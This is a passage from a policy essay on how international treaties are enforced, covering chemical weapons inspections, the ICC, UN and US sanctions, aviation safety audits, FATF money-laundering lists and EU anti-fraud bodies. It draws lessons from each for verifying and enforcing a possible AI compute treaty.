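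No party requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have preferred narrower missions agreed case by case, in countries including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. In April 2018 a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

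That would have been worth trying, but governments have understandable reasons to hold back. An accuser may have to reveal some of its intelligence, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to be innocent. The accused state might also retaliate with a request of its own. Some officials and analysts have worried that the procedure will lose its credibility as a deterrent if nobody uses it.

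The practical arrangements have gaps too. By May 2025, 51 parties had still not said where an inspection team should enter the country, and 20 had given no usable answer about visas for inspectors. Inspectors who have to wait for a visa may be unable to arrive on twelve hours' notice.

The OPCW's members have only modest penalties, similar to the IAEA's. They can suspend a state's membership rights, recommend joint measures against it, or take a grave case to the UN. They suspended Syria's vote in 2021, after OPCW investigators had blamed its air force for chemical attacks. AP reported in July 2026 that Syria had regained its voting rights after opening its weapons sites to inspectors. But in December 2024 rebels had overthrown the government responsible for the attacks, so the suspension can't explain much of Syria's cooperation.

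### American warrants and a burnt thumb

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, including searches by foreign inspectors. Congress therefore provided for warrants in the 1998 act that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22*, the owner of a site can turn inspectors away "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then ask a judge for a warrant.

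For a routine inspection, the government needs only an administrative warrant. It must show that the plant is required to report to the authorities and that the OPCW selected it properly, in some cases by a random draw, but it does not need to suspect the plant of wrongdoing. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, so the government must show probable cause and describe exactly what inspectors will search or seize. Anyone who wilfully blocks an authorised inspection commits an offence.

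American law is therefore hardest to satisfy when the suspicion is most serious. A foreign government might have only a good satellite image and an informant it refuses to identify, and that may not be enough for a judge. An AI treaty might therefore work better in the United States if it relied on frequent, randomly chosen inspections rather than a right to inspect on suspicion.

The treaty makes some allowance for such laws. Under Part X, a state must give the greatest access it can, taking its constitutional rules on searches into account. But Congress went further, letting the President refuse any inspection that may threaten national security and prohibiting samples from being sent to laboratories abroad. Article IX contains no right of refusal, so a president who refused an inspection would probably put the United States in breach of the treaty. A president could easily make the same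 national security claim about inspecting a data centre that trains models for the military.

The act's criminal provisions caused a different problem. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her friend pregnant. Over several months Bond put toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, letterbox and door knob. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison.

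In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that Bond's conviction under the act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention could not stand. Six held that Congress had not clearly intended the act to cover an ordinary local assault, which Pennsylvania could prosecute itself. The other three thought that the act did cover the assault, but that applying it to Bond was unconstitutional. The majority avoided the question of whether a treaty can give Congress power it otherwise lacks over local crimes. Federal prosecutors can still use the act against real chemical attacks.

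A federal AI law would probably have a stronger constitutional basis. Training a large model is a commercial activity that crosses state lines, so Congress could rely on its ordinary power over interstate commerce, an argument the government had given up in Bond's case. But vague treaty language about dangerous AI could easily cause a similar drafting problem if it were copied into a criminal code. The Convention defines toxic chemicals so broadly that, as the majority pointed out, a literal reading could make a criminal of a parent who considers poisoning the goldfish with vinegar. With a compute threshold, developers would at least know whether the law covers them.

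### The court that waits for states

Using poison gas in war is also a crime under the founding statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The court opened in The Hague in 2002 and is the main international body that prosecutes individuals. It can try people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, but it cannot try companies. It can normally act only if the suspect is a citizen of a party to the statute or the alleged crime took place on a party's territory, unless the UN Security Council refers the situation to it. Russia and China vetoed a referral of Syria in 2014.

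The ICC has 125 member states, but the United States, China and Russia have not joined. Even where the court has jurisdiction, national courts have the first claim to a case. Under the rule of complementarity, the ICC leaves a case alone if a state is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that state is unwilling or unable to do so genuinely. A state counts as unwilling if, for instance, it stages a trial to shield the suspect or delays without good reason. It may count as unable if its courts have collapsed or it cannot get hold of the accused. If no state is investigating or prosecuting, the ICC can proceed without proving bad faith.

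After the 2011 revolution, Libya wanted to try the former intelligence chief, Abdullah al-Senussi, and the dictator's son, Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, in its own courts. The ICC's judges let Libya try al-Senussi but kept Gaddafi's case, partly because a militia held him and the government couldn't get custody of him.

The Philippines is a closer example of a state that might protect its own people. Its government asked the ICC to stand aside because Philippine authorities were already investigating killings in former president Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs. In 2023 the judges refused, because the national inquiries concentrated on individual killings and low-ranking police, while the ICC's prosecutor was investigating a policy and the people behind it. A government might similarly prosecute the engineers who carried out a forbidden training run but not the executives who ordered it.

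The ICC has no police and depends on governments for arrests. Philippine police arrested Duterte in March 2025 and sent him to The Hague. He had fallen out with the government by then, which made the arrest easier. By the end of 2025, the court's judges had made about sixty arrest warrants public. The court had detained a little over twenty suspects, and around thirty were still free.

By then the court had convicted nine people of its core crimes, not counting a conviction that the appeal judges overturned. All nine had belonged to rebel groups or militias in Africa, and none was convicted for acts committed as a senior government official. The court had convicted five other people of interfering with witnesses.

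When a party fails to make an arrest, the judges can issue a finding against it and refer the matter to the Assembly of all the parties, or to the Security Council if the Council sent the case to the court. The Yugoslav tribunal claimed much the same powers in 1997. The table lists some of the best-known refusals.

| State | Wanted person on its territory | Finding | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Omar al-Bashir, president of Sudan, June 2015 | July 2017 | None |
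| Jordan | Omar al-Bashir, March 2017 | December 2017 | Appeal judges cancelled it in 2019 |
| Mongolia | Vladimir Putin, president of Russia, September 2024 | October 2024 | To the Assembly |
| Hungary | Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister of Israel, April 2025 | July 2025 | To the Assembly |
| Italy | Osama Njeem, Libyan prison chief, January 2025 | October 2025 | Judges postponed the decision |

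Italy had Njeem in custody but flew him home on a government aircraft. The Assembly can criticise a state for failing to surrender a suspect, but the statute provides no fine or suspension for it. A party can, however, lose its vote for falling two years behind on its dues.

Parties can also leave. Amnesty International's *24th session of the Assembly of States Parties* (2025) lists Mali, Niger, Burkina Faso and Hungary as having announced their withdrawal. Under the statute, a departing state must still cooperate in proceedings that began while it was a party, although the court has no better means of enforcing that duty than it has with current members.

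### Sanctions against the investigators

States can also use asset freezes and entry bans against investigators, as the United States has done with the ICC's staff. In April 2019 it revoked the visa of the prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, who had asked to investigate the war in Afghanistan, including alleged crimes by Americans. ICC judges rejected her request a week later, partly because they expected little cooperation, but appeal judges reversed the decision in 2020. The United States then imposed financial sanctions on her, which the next administration lifted in 2021.

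President Trump signed a much broader order on 6 February 2025, after the court had issued warrants for Netanyahu and a former Israeli defence minister. It allows the government to freeze the assets of court officials and anyone who helps them, and forbids Americans to provide them with services. It also bars sanctioned people and their close family from entering the United States, and the State Department can extend the ban to any employee of the court. According to Amnesty International, by November 2025 the United States had used the order to sanction the prosecutor, both deputy prosecutors, six judges, three Palestinian human rights organisations and a UN expert. It sanctioned two more judges in December.

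The United States objects that neither it nor Israel ever accepted the court's authority over its citizens. The court answers that a state can try foreigners for crimes on its own territory and can hand that power to an international court by treaty. This reasoning is close to that of the 1927 *Lotus* judgment and is the better legal argument, but it does not protect the court's judges from the effects of sanctions. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge under sanctions, has described losing his accounts with American companies and having a hotel booking in France cancelled.

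The judges had not withdrawn the warrants by the end of 2025, despite the sanctions. Amnesty International still considers the threat to the court existential, because similar sanctions on the court itself or its suppliers could cut off its banking and computer systems. Amnesty wants governments to pass "blocking statutes", which protect companies on their territory from the effects of another country's sanctions.

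An AI inspectorate would be at least as exposed to sanctions. It would need chips, cloud services and software, most of which come from a few countries, including those it would most need to inspect. A treaty could forbid its parties to sanction the inspectors, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its parties to issue visas to chemical weapons inspectors, but the ban would not bind countries that did not join.

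### Who should try an AI executive?

The practical case for national courts is strong. A national prosecutor can send police to a data centre, compel witnesses to testify and, in many countries, charge the company itself. The ICC can do none of this without help, and it requested a budget of about €194 million for 2026. It is also slow. It issued a warrant for Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman, a militia leader in Sudan, in 2007. He surrendered in 2020, and the court delivered its verdict in 2025. National trials can also take years, but a national judge can order the computers shut down while the case continues.

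The ICC also has no jurisdiction over building a forbidden AI system, because that is not one of its four crimes. Even if states made it one, as some supporters of a ban on superintelligence propose, the court would normally have no authority over Americans working in California or Chinese citizens working in Shenzhen unless their countries joined.

If states prosecute first, a government may protect its own companies. It may regard a leading AI developer as vital to its army and economy, or it may have ordered the forbidden run itself. Its prosecutors could then decline to bring charges, or settle for a small fine and declare the case closed.

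The standard reply is complementarity, under which national courts go first but an outside court can take over if their proceedings are a sham. A government may prosecute properly to avoid that. There is some evidence for this effect in Colombia, which set up a special court for crimes committed in its civil war while the ICC's prosecutor was examining the country. In 2021 the prosecutor closed the examination and left the work to Colombia. But Colombia wanted a peace settlement for its own reasons, so it is hard to know how much the ICC contributed.

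For AI, an outside court can make up for a state's failure to prosecute only if it can take custody of the defendant, and a state determined to shield an executive from its own judges is unlikely to hand that person over. The threat of prosecution would mainly affect people who travel abroad. The court also could not try the company unless the treaty departed from the ICC's rule that only human beings can stand trial.

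A second national court is a more promising backup. In the invented case where a company from state A exceeds the compute cap in state B, A might refuse to prosecute the company's directors. B, where the run took place, could still try them if it could take them into custody. An international body could help by deciding whether A's investigation was genuine, using the same tests the ICC applies, and by giving B's prosecutors evidence gathered to criminal-court standards.

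## Travel bans, blacklists and loss of certification since the 1990s

A government that cannot arrest an AI executive can still turn that person away at the border or freeze their money. It can also stop recognising safety certificates issued by the executive's home country, which hurts every company there. Since the 1990s states have used such penalties against terrorism, unsafe airlines and money laundering. International officials usually identify the offender, and national authorities and private companies carry out the penalties.

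### From a committee in New York to an airport

In the early 1990s the UN Security Council usually punished whole countries. Its embargo on Iraq caused severe hardship among ordinary Iraqis and left Saddam Hussein in power. The Council therefore turned to targeted sanctions, which apply to named people, companies and groups. They work in four steps:

1. The Council passes a resolution that sets the penalties and the grounds for listing someone. It also creates a committee on which all fifteen Council members sit.
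2. A panel of experts investigates who is breaking the rules. The North Korea panel dated from 2009 and had eight members, whom the Secretary-General appointed, according to Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. Such experts can trace ships, inspect seized cargo and question officials, but they cannot force anyone to answer.
3. A state proposes a name and gives its reasons. The committee decides by consensus, and silence normally counts as agreement, so the name goes on the list unless a member objects before a deadline.
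4. Every UN member must then apply the penalties under its own law. Border officers refuse the person entry or transit, although no state has to keep out its own citizens. Banks check their customers against the list and freeze any matching accounts.

For example, the committee for ISIL and Al-Qaida added one entry to its sanctions list on 26 March 2026, and Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board (2026) reported the change in *ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Regime*. Similar offices do this in other countries. The UN has no border guards or banks of its own, so a travel ban can fail if one airport on the person's route is careless.

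The consensus rule lets any of the Security Council's fifteen members, including the ten that serve two-year terms, block a listing to protect an ally. An American or Chinese AI executive could not be put on a UN list while their government objected. Other countries could still ban the executive on their own authority.

### Russia closes the North Korea panel

The Council renewed the North Korea panel unanimously for fourteen years. On 28 March 2024, thirteen members voted to renew it again, China abstained and Russia vetoed the renewal.

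The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* summarises the debate over Russia's veto. Russia's delegate called the sanctions outdated, objected that they had no end date, and accused the panel of recycling newspaper headlines and poor-quality photographs. Russia had wanted to tie the panel's renewal to a one-year limit on the sanctions. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to smashing a security camera before committing a crime. The American delegate said Russia used its veto because the panel had begun to report Russia's own violations.

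The American explanation is more convincing. Russia had supported the panel every year until it started buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. China also complained that the sanctions were open-ended and harmed ordinary North Koreans. That complaint has some merit, but closing the panel left the sanctions unchanged, with nobody at the UN to investigate breaches full time.

The panel stopped work on 30 April 2024. In October, eleven countries set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The members are the United States and ten of its allies and partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) reports that their steering committee first met in Washington in February 2025.

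The new Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team has kept producing evidence. Its first report concentrated on arms transfers between North Korea and Russia and on Russia's training of North Korean troops, the subject Russia had least wanted the old panel to pursue. The second covered hacking and North Koreans who take remote computing jobs abroad, according to the team's *Joint Statement on the Report Covering DPRK Cyber and IT Worker Activities* (2025).

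No veto can close the team, but it has less authority than the UN panel had. The panel included Russian and Chinese experts, so a finding that survived its internal arguments was hard to dismiss as Western propaganda. The team consists of governments that already opposed North Korea. North Korea calls the team's work illegal and irrelevant to the UN, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*, and a government that would rather not inspect a suspicious ship can easily use the same excuse. The Council's own committee on North Korea has not filled the gap, and it still had no chair when Security Council Report previewed its August 2026 meeting.

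Russia could end the panel on its own because the panel's mandate had to be renewed every year. If the Council had created it to last as long as the sanctions, Russia would have needed nine votes and the consent of the other permanent members to close it. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid this problem fairly easily by giving the investigators a permanent mandate that only a large majority can withdraw.

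### Kadi and the missing evidence

In October 2001 the UN committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of Al-Qaida. The European Union, which carries out UN sanctions through regulations that bind all its members, froze his assets. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing, and he sued the EU.

A lower EU court ruled in 2005 that it had almost no power to interfere, because the EU was carrying out a decision of the Security Council. In September 2008 the European Court of Justice disagreed. It held that an EU regulation must respect fundamental rights under EU law even when the EU passes it to obey the Security Council, though it claimed no power over the Security Council itself. It found that this regulation violated Kadi's rights to defend himself, to have a court review his case and to keep his property.

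The judges accepted that the EU could not warn Kadi before freezing his accounts, since he could have moved the money. But they ruled that the EU should have given him its reasons afterwards, so that he could reply and a court could check them. The judges left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could fix the procedure.

The EU then sent him the UN committee's short summary of its reasons, read his reply and listed him again. He sued again, and in 2013 the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons has a solid factual basis. The EU lost because it had produced no evidence for the allegations. It probably had little to produce, because the intelligence belonged to the government that had proposed the listing.

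This difficulty arises whenever one body names an offender and another imposes the penalty. The authority that freezes an account has to defend the freeze in court, and it may never have seen the evidence. If an AI body named an executive based on one state's secret intelligence, European governments would be in the same position. The AI body would need to gather at least some evidence that it could hand over, or persuade the state that supplied the intelligence to declassify enough for a judge.

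The Council responded to such lawsuits in December 2009 by creating an Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list, an independent reviewer to whom listed people can apply for removal. The Ombudsperson spends several months collecting information from governments, then questions the applicant, usually in person, and sends the committee a report with a recommendation. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after sixty days unless all the committee's members agree to keep the name or one of them asks the full Council to decide. A single government can therefore no longer keep someone on the list just by objecting in the committee.

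The committee received the case of one applicant, Yassine Chekkouri, in June 2023 and removed him from the blacklist fourteen months later, in August 2024 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson*, 2024). By March 2025 it had decided 105 cases that went through the whole procedure, granting 72 requests and refusing 33 (UN Office of the Ombudsperson, *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur*, 2025).

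A success rate of more than two-thirds suggests that many listings were weak or out of date. People with strong cases are more likely to apply, so the share of all listings that are wrong may be lower.

The review has serious limits. The Ombudsperson considers only whether there is good reason to list the person today, not whether the committee was right to list them originally. The UN Office of the Ombudsperson states that an applicant "has not been accorded due process at the time of his listing". The office also depends on governments for information, and in the two cases it completed between March and September 2024, seven states never replied. People on other UN lists, including the North Korean one, have no ombudsperson and must use a weaker procedure.

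The UN Office of the Ombudsperson also lacks money and full control of its own administration. Richard Malanjum, then Ombudsperson, complained repeatedly that the office's place inside the UN Secretariat undermined its independence. He resigned in March 2025, with effect from October. In one case that winter, the office had to postpone an interview because it couldn't pay for the journey.

### Aviation: one audit and several punishments

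Aviation regulators decide which countries to trust, and airlines suffer if their own country is not trusted. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, states recognise each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licences, provided the issuing state meets minimum standards set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. A state that departs from a standard must notify ICAO. According to Völkerrechtsblog, this modest duty has created a habit of compliance under the scrutiny of other states.

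Notification depends on governments reporting honestly, so since 1999 ICAO has also audited its members. Its auditors examine the national regulator, including its laws, inspector training and procedures for licensing airlines. If they find that a government is letting airlines fly without meeting the minimum requirements, and that this creates an immediate risk, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern". If the government doesn't fix the problem within a short time, ICAO publishes the concern, but it has no power to ground aircraft.

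Countries that receive the flights can do much more. Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has rated foreign regulators in two categories. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer checks, but may not add new ones. American airlines may not sell seats on these airlines' flights under their own flight numbers.

The EU publishes a list of airlines that it bans or restricts in its airspace. It can list a single airline or every airline that a particular country certifies. The EU created the list after an Egyptian charter aircraft crashed in the Red Sea in January 2004, killing all 148 people on board, most of them French tourists. Switzerland had already banned the airline, Flash Airlines, but the passengers had no way of knowing.

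In January 2015, ICAO auditors found that Thailand's regulator was not properly checking airlines before certifying them. Budget airlines had expanded quickly, and the regulator had too few qualified inspectors. In March, Japan blocked new charter flights by Thai airlines, and other Asian countries imposed their own restrictions. Thailand's military government then used its emergency powers to speed up reform. It still missed ICAO's deadline, and ICAO published its concern on 18 June. On 1 December the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2, though Thailand later regained its earlier rating. The EU examined the same problems and decided not to ban any Thai airline.

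Thailand broke up its aviation department and created a new authority to regulate airlines. Foreign experts helped train the authority's staff, and airlines with international routes had to apply for their certificates again. ICAO withdrew its safety concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's Category 1 rating until April 2025, more than nine years after the downgrade.

The American downgrade disrupted no existing Thai flights, because Thai Airways had dropped its last route to the United States for commercial reasons a few weeks earlier, but it prevented any Thai airline from starting one for nine years. The earlier Asian restrictions probably mattered more, because they affected routes that the airlines were selling at the time.

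Letting each country set its own penalty had advantages. Japan could act within weeks without waiting for ICAO's members to agree, and the EU could decide that a ban would go too far. But a country can use a safety rating to protect its own airlines, or leave a poor rating in place because it has few staff to repeat the assessment. The penalised country can cite ICAO's audit as an independent opinion, but the FAA doesn't have to follow it.

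*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, recommends certifying countries for AI on a similar model. Officials can refuse to let an aircraft land, but an AI company that has lost access to a foreign market can still serve customers there over the internet unless the government blocks the service or stops customers paying for it. Restricting the company's supply of chips would work better, since most countries have to import them.

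### The money-laundering lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. It has no founding treaty, and its standards are formally only recommendations, but most governments have promised to follow them.

Governments check one another in what FATF calls a mutual evaluation. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026) describes the process. A team of about five experts, including at least one specialist each in law, finance and policing, studies the country's rules and spends about ten working days there. At least 27 weeks of drafting and argument follow before FATF's members meet to discuss the report. The members decide the final wording, so the country cannot veto the result and the experts cannot publish their own version.

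FATF publishes two lists three times a year. Countries on the grey list have serious weaknesses but have promised to fix them under closer monitoring. The blacklist is for countries that FATF regards as dangerous and uncooperative. In the worst cases it asks members to apply countermeasures, which require their banks to restrict or refuse business with the country. Up to 2020, FATF had asked for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020, *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*). It added Myanmar to the blacklist in 2022, but at first asked members only for extra checks.

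FATF was slow to adopt public lists. In 1991 its members could not agree even on a list of countries with good systems. Between 2000 and 2001 they named 23 countries as uncooperative. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) strongly criticised the process, however, and by 2006 every country was off the list. The present lists date from 2010.

Grey-listing can affect a country's access to banking even though FATF does not order any bank to act. Lagarda and Verastegui explain that many banks use automated systems that rate each country's risk and update when FATF publishes its decision. A customer in a newly listed country may then have to supply more documents or face lower limits on payments. A large foreign bank may decide that handling payments for the country's small banks is no longer worthwhile, and drop them. FATF's members thus penalize the country without voting for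 a penalty, but they cannot control how large the penalty is or who bears it, and a farmer whose relatives send money from abroad may lose more than a corrupt minister does.

### How much does a listing cost?

Economists disagree about whether these lists do much financial damage. The damage is hard to measure, mainly because FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and investors may be leaving those countries anyway.

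Morse (2019) provided the best-known evidence that markets punish listed countries. She compared cross-border bank liabilities, roughly what banks owe to foreign depositors and lenders, when countries were on and off the lists between 2010 and 2015. Listing was associated with a fall of about 15% in these liabilities.

Case-Ruchala and Nance repeated the analysis and found that it rested on a small part of the data. Morse had controlled for factors such as inflation, growth and public debt, and the software dropped every observation that lacked one of these figures. That left 656 of 3,288 observations and 10 of 47 listed countries. When they removed the controls but kept the same ten countries, the fall remained, but with all 47 included they could no longer distinguish it from zero. They also found no effect on foreign investment in shares and bonds.

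This is a strong objection to Morse's estimate but weaker evidence that listing does no harm. The comparison with all 47 countries does not control for a country's economic condition, so other changes could hide a real effect. The ten countries with complete figures may also be more or less exposed to foreign banks than the rest.

In a working paper for the IMF, Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated a much larger effect. Their main sample covered 81 mostly emerging and developing economies from 2000 to 2017, of which 28 had been on the grey list. They used an equation of this form:

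capital inflow = α × listed + controls + country effect + error

Here *listed* is 1 in the quarters around a grey-listing and 0 otherwise, the country effect allows for each country's usual level of inflows, and α is the effect of grey-listing on inflows, which they wanted to estimate. Choosing the controls was the hard part, because they had 2,842 candidates. They used a machine-learning method called lasso, which penalises complicated equations and so discards variables that add little. They ran it once to find the variables that predict capital inflows and once to find those that predict listing, then controlled for every variable selected in either run. This reduces the risk that researchers choose, even unconsciously, controls that produce the result they expected.

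Grey-listing cut inflows by an estimated 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.6% to 10.5%. These percentages are of quarterly GDP, so a country that produces $100 billion a year would lose about $1.9 billion of inflows in a quarter (7.6% of $25 billion), which is still a severe shock.

The estimate is probably too high, because it covers the three quarters before the listing as well as those after it and so also reflects trouble that had already begun. With a window of one quarter on each side, it fell to 4.8%. Capital was already flowing out of the countries a few quarters before FATF's announcement, which suggests that local investors knew about problems of some kind. Grey-listings also made up less than 1% of the observations. Kida and Paetzold tested their result by adding artificial observations similar to the real ones and got much the same result, but this cannot replace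 evidence from more countries.

Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of publication from that of the earlier bad news. They studied 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, using records of bank payments as well as capital flows. With a method similar to Kida and Paetzold's, they found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. With another, they looked for a sudden drop at the moment of listing and found one of 1.2% to 1.4%. After FATF removed a country from the list, inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of the loss, perhaps because banks find it easier to end a relationship than to start a new one.

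| Study | Countries that had been listed | Period | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | 10 | 2010–2015 | Cross-border bank liabilities fall by about 15% |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | 47 | 2010–2015 | No clear effect on the same liabilities |
| Kida and Paetzold | 28 | 2000–2017 | Capital inflows fall by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 45 | Mostly 2005–2022 | Inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP |

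The 2026 estimates are the most believable of these, because they cover more listed countries than Kida and Paetzold did and their method is meant to account for anticipation. For the country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, they imply a loss of roughly $0.3 to $0.65 billion in a quarter. But an election or a banking scandal in the same quarter as a listing could explain some of the apparent loss. The data also miss money that moves through informal dealers or cryptocurrencies after banks become harder to use, so the total loss may be smaller.

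Kida and Paetzold describe an earlier study of international payment messages from 2004 to 2014, which found that the number of payments sent to a country fell by 7% to 10% after it was grey-listed. Other early studies found little or no consistent effect on bank flows.

None of this shows whether the lists reduce money laundering. The studies also miss governments that reformed in time to avoid a listing. If the threat worked perfectly, economists would have no listed countries to study and might wrongly conclude that the lists had no effect.

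### Help or punishment?

In the 1990s scholars of international law and politics argued about why states break treaties. In 1993 two American lawyers, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, proposed what became known as the management theory. They argued that governments mostly try to keep their promises, because governments negotiate the terms themselves and usually find it easier to follow a settled rule than to reconsider it every time. In their view, most breaches happen because the rule is unclear, the state lacks the money or staff to apply it, or change takes time. They considered sanctions expensive and hard to organise, and recommended reporting, technical help and patient discussion instead.

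George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 with the enforcement theory. They accepted that compliance was generally high but thought this was because most treaties require little. They measured a treaty's depth by how far it moves a state from what it would have done without the treaty. A cap on AI training that no company in a country plans to exceed is shallow for that country, so full compliance there would not show whether punishment is necessary. A deeper treaty raises the gain from cheating, which is G in the deterrence condition d × f × a × P > G, so the expected penalty on the left has to rise as well.

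Restrictions and outside help both mattered in Thailand. It had too few trained inspectors and needed foreign experts and new laws to solve the problem, which seems to fit the Chayeses' view that states often breach treaties because they lack the capacity to comply. But the shortage had built up over years in which the government could have hired more people. The government used emergency powers only after Japan began to turn flights away, and money for reform was available once airlines stood to lose from the restrictions.

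Austria is a better test, because it did not need help. For years it let people open savings accounts without giving their names, and many Austrians wanted to keep them. FATF reviewed and criticised the practice without success. In February 2000 it threatened to suspend Austria's membership unless the government acted, and within months Austria passed a law to phase the accounts out. The European Commission was also taking Austria to court over the accounts, so FATF's threat was not the only cause. Still, Austria changed its law under pressure from both bodies, after years of discussion between experts had not been enough.

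However, Case-Ruchala and Nance note that some countries on FATF's 2000 list of uncooperative countries complied fully, some partly and some not at all. They also cite Nance's earlier argument that FATF had more influence when it spread knowledge than when it emphasised enforcement. That pattern is hard to interpret, since an organisation is likely to turn to punishment when persuasion has already failed. Similarly, Iran and North Korea have been punished most heavily and have complied least, but this does not prove that punishment is useless, because FATF reserves its harshest measures for governments that have refused everything else.

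North Korea is the hardest case for both theories. Its government values nuclear weapons more than trade, and training or advice would not change that. The Security Council has sanctioned the country since 2006, yet its nuclear arsenal has grown. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom could answer that the punishment was never strong enough, especially once Russia started trading openly with North Korea. This is plausible, but a defender of their theory could say the same after any failure. To test the theory, someone would have to say in advance how large a penalty should be enough.

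On balance, the records support offering help first, backed by a credible threat of lost access. The grey list already works like this. A country agrees a plan with FATF and gets time and advice, while its banks have a strong interest in seeing the plan finished. Case-Ruchala and Nance's doubts matter less than they might seem to, because a government will act on a loss it expects even if economists cannot find one afterwards, though governments may eventually notice if the loss is small.

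An AI treaty would ask little of most parties and a great deal of a few. A country with two data centres and no company near the compute threshold mainly needs trained inspectors and a model law to copy in order to comply. A government that hopes to gain a military lead from its next training run needs a reason to give that up, and the threat of losing foreign chips or customers might provide one. This threat would work best on countries that depend on imports, and much less well on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips that other governments would be trying to withhold.

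## Bodies that collect evidence and name offenders, 1999 to 2026

Before a government freezes a company's money or turns its director away at the border, somebody has to establish who broke the rules, and states have often given this job to bodies that cannot punish anyone. European Union governments wanted help against cross-border fraud but also wanted to keep control of criminal prosecution. During the Syrian war, many governments wanted international prosecutions, but Russia could veto them at the Security Council, so they settled for collecting evidence until a court could use it.

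### A fraud office that could only advise

The EU created its anti-fraud office, OLAF (the initials of its French name), in 1999 to investigate fraud against the EU budget, such as rigged tenders for EU-funded roads and false customs declarations. Its investigators can inspect premises and collect documents but cannot charge anyone. When they find signs of a crime, OLAF sends a "judicial recommendation" to national prosecutors, who decide what to do with it.

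Most recommendations have not led to charges. The European Court of Auditors reviewed those from 2009 to 2016, and OLAF (2026) gives figures for the years since 2021.

| | 2009–2016 | 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations to prosecutors | 541 | 145 |
| Decisions by prosecutors | 308 | 73 |
| Indictments | 137 | 27 |
| Indictments as a share of decisions | 44.5% | 37% |
| Indictments as a share of all recommendations | 25% | 19% |

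The bottom row gives a rough real-world value for *a*, the chance in the deterrence formula that states act on a finding. That value is still generous, because an indictment only starts a trial and the auditors could find no figures on convictions.

OLAF analysed why prosecutors had dismissed cases it sent them between 2008 and 2015. Of the dismissals, 56% were for insufficient evidence, 22% were because the conduct was not a crime under national law, and 14% were because the time limit for bringing charges had passed.

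The auditors thought the 56% was misleading. National officials, academics and OLAF's own staff told them that the main problem was the age of the cases. OLAF took about two months to select a case and 22 months to investigate it, so if it learned of a fraud after a year, a prosecutor received the file three years after the event. The prosecutor then had to investigate again under national law, and most of the prosecutors the auditors interviewed had heard nothing from OLAF before its final report.

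National results also vary a lot. Bulgarian authorities dropped five cases that OLAF had recommended between 2021 and 2025 and brought no charges in any, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Brings No Charges on EU Anti-Fraud Office Recommendations Since 2021*.

OLAF has done better at getting money back. It recommended the recovery of €8.3 billion between 2016 and 2025, and authorities have so far recovered €5.9 billion. The European Commission can deduct misspent money from its payments to a member state without waiting for a criminal trial, which probably helps. Advice seems to work best when the recipient has a simple remedy and gains from using it.

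### What a European prosecutor changed

Twenty EU member states agreed in October 2017 to create the European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO), which began work in June 2021. It investigates and prosecutes crimes against the EU budget. All EU member states except Denmark, Hungary and Ireland now take part.

The office is only partly centralised. Its delegated prosecutors investigate in their own countries and bring their cases before national judges. Prosecutors from across the EU supervise them from Luxembourg in small groups called chambers. A government can no longer suppress a case just by pressuring its own chief prosecutor, and the office doesn't have to persuade a second authority to open the case.

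EPPO's *Customs and VAT fraud are reshaping the criminal ecosystem in the EU* (2026) reports 3,602 active cases at the end of 2025, with estimated damage of €67.27 billion. During the year the office filed 275 indictments against 1,438 people. Its conviction rate is close to 95%. Judges approved freezing €1.13 billion, but the authorities froze only €289 million.

By comparison, OLAF's recommendations led to about 17 indictments a year in the earlier period. The contrast exaggerates what the EPPO added, because national prosecutors were already bringing many such cases. Poland alone issued 446 indictments for fraud involving EU money between 2013 and 2016. The EPPO also handles a great deal of VAT fraud. Still, the EPPO removed the handover at which many of OLAF's cases had ended.

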